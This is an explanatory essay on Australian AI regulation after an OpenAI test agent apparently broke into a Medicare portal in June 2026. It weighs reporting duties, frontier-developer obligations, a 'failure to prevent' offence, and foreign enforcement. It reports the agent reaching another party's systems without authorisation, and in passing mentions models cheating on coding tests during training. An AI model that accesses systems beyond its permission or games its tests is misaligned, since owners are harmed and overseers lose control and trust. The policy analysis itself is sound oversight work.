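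But OpenAI's restraint would not have protected the portal from anyone else. Criminals and foreign governments can run their own agents, including on open-weight models that no company supervises, and they won't report what they did. Protecting the portal from them is the owner's duty, and the government seems to agree. Within a week of the disclosure it was planning to retire vulnerable old systems faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026).

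Each duty can therefore be complete without reducing the other. Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% would encourage each side to point at the other's share. Asking what each should pay for is more useful. Services Australia would have had to repair the portal whoever found the flaw, so the government should pay for that. The cost of working out what the agent had done and checking the other systems it might have visited arose only because OpenAI let it loose. OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could reasonably pay that cost.

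## Whether to regulate AI by existing law or by new law

In June 2026 no Australian law clearly required OpenAI to keep its test agents out of other people's computers, or to tell the owners when an agent got in. OpenAI decided for itself whom to tell and how soon. The government now wants to legislate both duties, less than a year after it dropped a broader plan for AI legislation.

### Four options

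People who argue about "regulating AI" often have different laws in mind. Australia has considered four:

- Technology-neutral law alone. This is law that applies to conduct whether or not anyone uses AI. A bank whose chatbot misleads a customer about fees breaches consumer law, just as it would if a teller had done it.
- Targeted amendments. Parliament keeps the existing acts and changes one when AI exposes a gap. In 2024 it amended the Criminal Code so that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent clearly covered deepfakes.
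- Binding duties on frontier developers. A new law tells the few companies that build the most capable models how to test and secure them and what to report. A hospital that uses one of the models gets no new duties.
- One general AI act. A single law covers AI across the economy, with heavier duties for riskier uses. It applies to businesses that use AI as well as to developers.

A country can combine these. The federal government has leaned towards each of them at some point since 2024.

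| Date | Government's position | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Existing law and voluntary ethics principles | Technology-neutral law |
| September 2024 | Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | General act, though the legal form was open |
| December 2025 | Existing law, with changes where necessary | Technology-neutral law and targeted amendments |
| July to September 2026 | Standards for data centres and AI training, a digital duty of care, privacy reform | Targeted amendments, plus new law for infrastructure |
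| November 2026 | Safety duties and a regulator for frontier companies | Duties on frontier developers |

### The ten guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed the guardrails in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and published a voluntary standard for businesses that wanted to start early. An organisation that developed or used high-risk AI would have had to:

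1. set up and publish a process for accountability
2. manage risks
3. protect its systems and control the quality of its data
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards
5. keep humans able to intervene
6. tell people when they were dealing with AI
7. let people challenge decisions that affected them
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders could check
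10. undergo an assessment certifying that it had done all this.

An AI system could count as high-risk because of how it was used, for example to screen job applicants. An advanced general-purpose model would also count as high-risk, because nobody could foresee everything people might do with it. The department left open whether to put the guardrails into existing acts one by one, into a framework law that amended those acts, or into a single AI act.

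In November 2024 a Senate inquiry called for dedicated AI legislation covering the whole economy. This was its main recommendation, and it also wanted general-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the inquiry, with David Shoebridge of the Greens as his deputy, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that governing AI was one of the century's great policy problems, but wanted safeguards that did not hinder AI's opportunities.

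The government took 16 months to reply. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources records that ministers tabled the response on 1 April 2026, the day the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic. Tim Ayres had replaced Husic in May 2025, and the government had dropped the guardrails that December, when its National AI Plan kept to existing law. For a major AI incident, the plan relied on the existing crisis management framework, which the rapid review later found had not suited the OpenAI case.

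The guardrails might not have helped with the case of OpenAI's agent either. They were written mainly for AI that organisations supplied or used in Australia, and the agent was an internal test model. None of the ten guardrails required a developer to report an incident to the government. They were strongest on ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, where the November 2026 proposals do very little.

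### Duty of care, privacy and training conditions

The law firm Lander & Rogers wrote that AI regulation was "firmly back on the agenda" after Albanese's speech in July 2026, but that the speech gave little detail. The speech was about data centres and copyright. Five days later a group of ministers published their priorities for consumers. These would mostly change existing law.

The Australian Government promised to legislate a digital duty of care. The present Online Safety Act works largely through complaints, so the regulator tends to act after harmful material is online. The law firm Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* explained that a duty of care would require companies to assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. The maker of a companion chatbot, for instance, would need to work out how it responds to a suicidal teenager before releasing it.

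The attorney-general is also consulting on a second round of privacy reform. Parliament's 2024 changes already included some of what Gadens expected in it, such as a children's privacy code. The newer part would tighten the rules on consent and on how companies collect, use and disclose personal information, which could restrict AI companies that gather Australians' photographs and posts for training.

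Other ministers took on AI in workplaces, "surveillance pricing" (charging each customer a price based on data about them) and government decisions made by computer. An earlier case of such decisions was the Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It used simple income averaging rather than AI, so a law about AI would not have covered it. Fraser (2026), a researcher on automated decision-making, welcomed the government's renewed energy in July.

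None of these reforms would clearly have covered the Medicare intrusion. A duty of care protects the users of a service, and Services Australia was not using OpenAI's agent. The privacy reforms protect personal information, and the agent apparently took none.

The September consultation paper came closer, because it proposed safety duties for companies that train AI in Australia. These duties would not apply to a company that trained its models in Texas. In August, Mansour and colleagues could not tell what the promised conditions on AI training meant.

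### The November package

On 10 November Albanese proposed duties for frontier companies, wherever they train their models. The companies would have to abide by the safeguards "when operating in Australia" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), Reuters reported that the protections would form part of the AI legislation due in Parliament in 2027, and the Guardian listed six duties. The table compares those duties with what happened in June.

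| Duty under consideration | Likely effect on the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Large: the agent was still in training and evaluation |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Large: OpenAI could have foreseen that an agent with internet access might break into something |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Warning in mid-August instead of September |
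| Allow independent evaluation of models | Small, unless the evaluators saw unreleased models |
| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Small: OpenAI already published one |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | None at the time |

"Every stage" may be the most important phrase in the list, because a law that covered only models on sale would have left out the model that caused the trouble. AI companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so a law that applied only from release would miss much of the risk.

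Reports differ on how settled the duties are. According to Xinhua, Albanese said the standards "will require" independent evaluation, security controls and notification, while the Guardian reported that the government would "consider" all six duties. The rapid review, which the government has accepted in full, recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting, so ministers have gone further than the review on this point.

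White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted reporting that "occurs immediately" when AI "goes rogue". The government has not announced a deadline for such reports. Operators of critical infrastructure must already report the worst cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72 hours. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by about 15 August, instead of emailing on 10 September.

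Defining an incident will be harder than deciding how many hours companies have to report one. The review's phrase, "misaligned behaviour", could include a model cheating on a coding test, which happens often in training. If companies had to report every such case, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. A better rule would require a report when a model gets past the controls on somebody else's system, or seriously tries to, whether or not it does any damage.

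Albanese promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts. Toby Walsh, the computer scientist, told the Guardian that fines don't work on companies this rich: "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. The Privacy Act gives some idea of how large a fine could be. Its maximum for a serious breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained and 30% of turnover during the breach. That turnover counts only sales connected with Australia, so a company with A$500 million of Australian sales a year could face a fine of about A$150 million for a breach that lasted a year. A fine of that size would matter far more to the budget of a local manager than to a company worth hundreds of billions. Basing the maximum on worldwide turnover would be the obvious way to meet Walsh's objection.

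In an October letter to Albanese, the parliamentary committee on AI asked for a permanent inquiry to monitor AI and for rapid reviews of new regulation, Xinhua reported. One senator was concerned that the government had vetted the letter first, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

### A "failure to prevent" offence

The review's eighth recommendation is for the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police and Home Affairs on two possible changes to criminal law, and it could adopt either or both. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" with the new duties. The second is a separate offence. According to Bot Mutiny, a company would be guilty if it was "responsible for developing" a model and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the model's "harmful conduct".

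Australia already has a similar offence for bribery. Since September 2024 a company has been guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not show that any executive knew. Applying this approach to AI would remove the difficulty with intention that makes the existing hacking offences a poor fit. Burke compared it to gun safety, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

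Three parts of the AI version need careful drafting. The first is the term "harmful conduct". Albanese said the Medicare intrusion had only a minor effect on people's privacy, so a court might find that it caused no harm of the relevant kind. An offence based on unauthorised access would be more certain.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable steps. If the test is what other AI companies do, a careless industry sets a low standard for itself, so the regulator's standards could be a better test. The bribery law requires the company to prove its defence, but the recommendation's wording suggests that prosecutors might have to prove the failure, using evidence held mostly by the company.

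The offence is hard to apply to open-weight models because their developer is "responsible for developing" a model that someone else may later strip of its safeguards and use to attack a power station. Reasonable steps might mean testing models before release and withholding dangerous versions. If the offence required more than that, it could end the release of models that Australia might want as a fallback.

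### The Productivity Commission's case against new law

The Productivity Commission made the best-known argument for existing law in August 2025, when it asked the government to pause work on the guardrails. In outline:

1. Most harm from AI is of a familiar kind, such as fraud, discrimination or a faulty product, and existing law already covers it.
2. Rules that apply only to AI cost businesses money and make them slower to adopt it, and most of Australia's economic gain depends on adoption.
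3. Investors can go to countries with lighter rules.
4. The government should therefore look for gaps first, fix them in existing law where it can, and write AI-specific law only as a last resort.

The second premise was a serious objection to the guardrails. If the commission's estimated gain of A$116 billion a year builds up evenly over a decade, a rule that delayed all adoption by a year would leave output in the tenth year A$11.6 billion lower. The guardrails covered only high-risk uses, but if those accounted for a tenth of the gain, the loss would still be more than A$1 billion a year. Some of the duties would also have duplicated existing ones, since the medicines regulator already assesses AI software that diagnoses disease.

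The same premise is a weak argument against duties on frontier developers. If a company needed 40 more staff to comply, at A$500,000 each, the cost would be A$20 million a year, spread over customers worldwide. A Brisbane accountant who used the company's model would have no extra paperwork.

The third premise depends on what triggers the rule. A company can avoid a condition on training in Australia by training elsewhere, so the country can lose a data centre. But it could escape a duty on everyone who sells to Australians only by giving up its Australian customers or withholding some products from them. Apple and Meta withheld AI features in Europe in 2024 and blamed European rules. So the November duties should deter less building than the September conditions, though they create a greater risk that Australians lose access to products.

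In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), AAP described the government's attempt to punish poor safety without discouraging investment as a tightrope walk. Austrade, the government's trade agency, seems less worried. Its *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* presents the AI standards to foreign investors as an attraction, and predicts that they will be the first such framework that any government has legislated. They would be the first only in combining data centre and training rules, since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024.

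Investors have stronger grounds to complain about the government's changes of direction. It proposed broad mandatory rules in 2024, abandoned them in 2025 and promised narrower ones twice in 2026. A company planning a site to run for twenty years can budget more easily for a known cost than for rules that may change again.

### Gaps in existing law

The main argument for new law is that the commission's first premise is false for one kind of company. The June incident shows the gaps in existing law fairly well.

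Australia's reporting laws apply to the holder of the data or the operator of the affected system. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a serious breach of personal information that it holds. Critical infrastructure operators must report attacks on their own assets, and businesses that pay a ransom to hackers must report the payment. A company whose software breaks into a system has no equivalent duty, because the drafters assumed that intruders would be criminals, who would not report themselves.

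Other existing laws are no more help. The hacking offences depend on intention, and consumer law mainly protects customers. An agency could sue a developer for negligence to recover the cost of cleaning up, but it would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care. No Australian court has decided whether the developer of an AI agent owes such a duty.

A supporter of the commission could answer that Parliament can fix all this by amending existing acts. It could add AI developers to the Cyber Security Act 2024, which already contains the ransom rule, and put the new offence in the Criminal Code. This is a good answer, and amendment is probably the quickest way to get a reporting duty. It works less well for security controls during training or independent evaluation of models, because no existing act deals with those and no existing regulator has the staff to enforce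 them.

The rapid review gives a further reason for binding rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued that market incentives push companies to build capable systems quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". A company that delays a model for another month of testing loses sales to rivals that don't, but it loses much less if the law requires the extra month of everyone selling in the same market.

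### Public opinion

In a University of Queensland survey in November 2025, 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Ninety per cent said they would trust AI more if Australia had an AI safety institute working to understand the risks. The second figure is weaker evidence, because people usually say yes when asked whether a sensible-sounding institution would reassure them, and the question did not include the cost.

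In a 47-country study published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, about 77% of Australian respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, and only 30% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. The same share believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the lowest figure of any country in the study.

These results, which predate the OpenAI incident, show that a large majority favoured doing something. They don't show which of the four options people want, and few respondents could have said how a frontier duty differs from a general act. The results are most useful as evidence against the commission's second premise. If distrust keeps people from using AI, rules they believe in could increase adoption. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this argument in November, writing that AI will not spread through the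 economy if people do not trust it. The argument is plausible, though Australians already use AI heavily while telling pollsters they distrust it.

### What the AI Safety Institute cannot do

The AI Safety Institute, which had only recently gained a general manager by July 2026, has no enforcement powers. It can ask a company for a model, but the company decides whether to provide it, which version, and for how long. Supporters of a regulator argue that voluntary testing fails when a test could delay or prevent a launch, which is when the government most needs the result.

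The usual reply is that companies are frank with an institute because it cannot punish them, and that they would share less if its testers passed everything to an enforcement agency. The separate regulator in the November plan is meant to allow for this. According to White, it would monitor compliance and work with the institute on technical oversight. Companies' frankness will depend on what the institute has to pass on, so the bill should spell that out. For example, the institute could keep early test results to itself but have to report a danger that the developer refused to fix.

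"Independent evaluation" also requires a suitable evaluator. The institute is too small to examine every frontier model thoroughly, and a firm that the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. Australia could accept evaluations from Britain's AI Security Institute and focus its own testing on what Britain would not cover, such as how a model behaves towards Australian government systems. Companies would also not have to repeat the same tests in every country.

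### American pressure

Nearly all the companies that the November duties would cover are American. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules discriminated against those companies. The US Trade Representative's 2025 report on trade barriers listed Australia's scheme to make platforms pay for news and its plan for local content on streaming services.

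These complaints were about money and media, and they came before Australia proposed any safety duties for frontier companies. Their link to the AI standards is weaker. Corrs Chambers Westgarth noted that the Office of AI would design the standards in consultation with industry and "trading partners". This is ordinary practice, but it gives the US government a chance to object before there is a bill. The threat over chips matters more to Australia than the tariffs, because every data centre it hopes for depends on American chips.

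The government can make the rules harder to attack as anti-American. A law that defines frontier companies by their computing power and revenue would also cover large Chinese developers that sell in Australia, and its duties could match California's. The US government has also ordered Anthropic to withdraw models and accepted its promise of prompt notice about misuse, so it would be in a weak position to complain if Australia asked to be notified too.

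### A model trained and run abroad

Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The question matters because OpenAI was presumably training and running the model outside Australia and had not offered it to Australians.

Parliament can make law about things that happen overseas, so the location of the computers is not a legal obstacle. The hacking offences in the Criminal Code, for example, already apply when the result of the conduct occurs in Australia. The difficulties concern what the new duties apply to and whether anyone can enforce them.

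| Who runs the agent that gets in | Hacking offences today | Proposed frontier duties | Proposed "failure to prevent" offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with Australian customers, testing an unreleased model (the June case) | Fail without intention | Apply if they cover the whole company; may not if they cover only products sold here | Applies if the harm is serious enough |
| A foreign customer, using that company's public model | Apply to the customer if the customer intended it | Apply to the company | Might apply to the company if its safeguards were poor |
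| A developer with no Australian business | Fail without intention | Probably do not apply | Could apply, but would be hard to enforce |
| An anonymous person running an open-weight model | Apply, if police can find the person | Apply to the developer only if it operates in Australia | Might apply to the developer; hard to prove |

For the June case, the answer depends on a choice the drafters have not yet made. If the duties cover everything a frontier company does once it operates in Australia, OpenAI would have had to secure its test agent and report the intrusion. If they cover only models a company offers here, the law would not cover the incident that prompted it. The promise of controls at all stages of development suggests the broader version.

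Australian courts have applied local law to foreign companies with local customers. In 2016 the Federal Court fined Valve, an American games company with no Australian office, A$3 million for misleading Australian customers about refunds. OpenAI has an office in Sydney, government customers and plans for a data centre, so it would have strong reasons to pay a fine.

A company with no staff or assets in Australia can ignore a regulator's order. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, collected Australians' photographs from the internet. In 2021 the privacy commissioner found that Clearview had broken the law and ordered it to delete the photographs. Clearview challenged the finding and largely lost, but in 2024 the commissioner decided not to pursue the matter, although there was no public confirmation that the company had deleted the images.

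Getting evidence is a problem even when a company cooperates, because the records of a training run are in the United States. Australia's CLOUD Act agreement will not help, since neither country may use it to target people in the other. The new law would therefore need to make companies keep logs of their agents' actions and produce them on request. As a last resort, the regulator could stop a company from selling in Australia.

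A regulator can do little about the last two rows of the table, so Australia will have to depend on secure websites and cooperation between police forces.

### The European Union, California and Britain

The European Union has a general AI act of the kind Australia decided against. The act's duties for high-risk uses, the nearest equivalent of the guardrails, have been postponed to December 2027, but its rules for general-purpose models already apply. A model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

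California chose to impose duties only on frontier developers. Its law, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations used to train a model and puts the heavier duties on developers with revenue above US$500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is US$1 million for each violation, which gives some support to Walsh's view.

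The Californian and European laws would probably both have missed the Medicare intrusion. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and Europe's mostly covers serious harm. An agent that reads some program files on a Canberra agency's server does not fit easily into either definition. Australia's review proposed wider reporting, covering misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents". This wording is the most original part of the Australian plan, and the part companies have most reason to lobby against.

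Britain has no comparable law and relies on voluntary testing and its existing regulators. The Commons committee's November report identifies ten gaps in British law, which also make a useful checklist for the Australian bill.

| Gap in British law | Australia's November package |
|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | Not yet |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Yes, if the duty to allow evaluation is enforceable |
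| Independent verification of safety claims | Yes |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly, through security controls at every stage |
| Safety evidence before release | Partly, through published frameworks |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | Not announced |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Not announced |
| Liability and redress | Possible criminal offence; nothing announced on compensation |
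| Protection for whistleblowers | Under study, as part of protecting people who report incidents |

The most important gap is the lack of a power to stop a model. If a regulator learned that an AI agent was moving through hospital computer systems, it could demand a report and later a fine, but nothing announced so far would let it order the company to shut the agent down.
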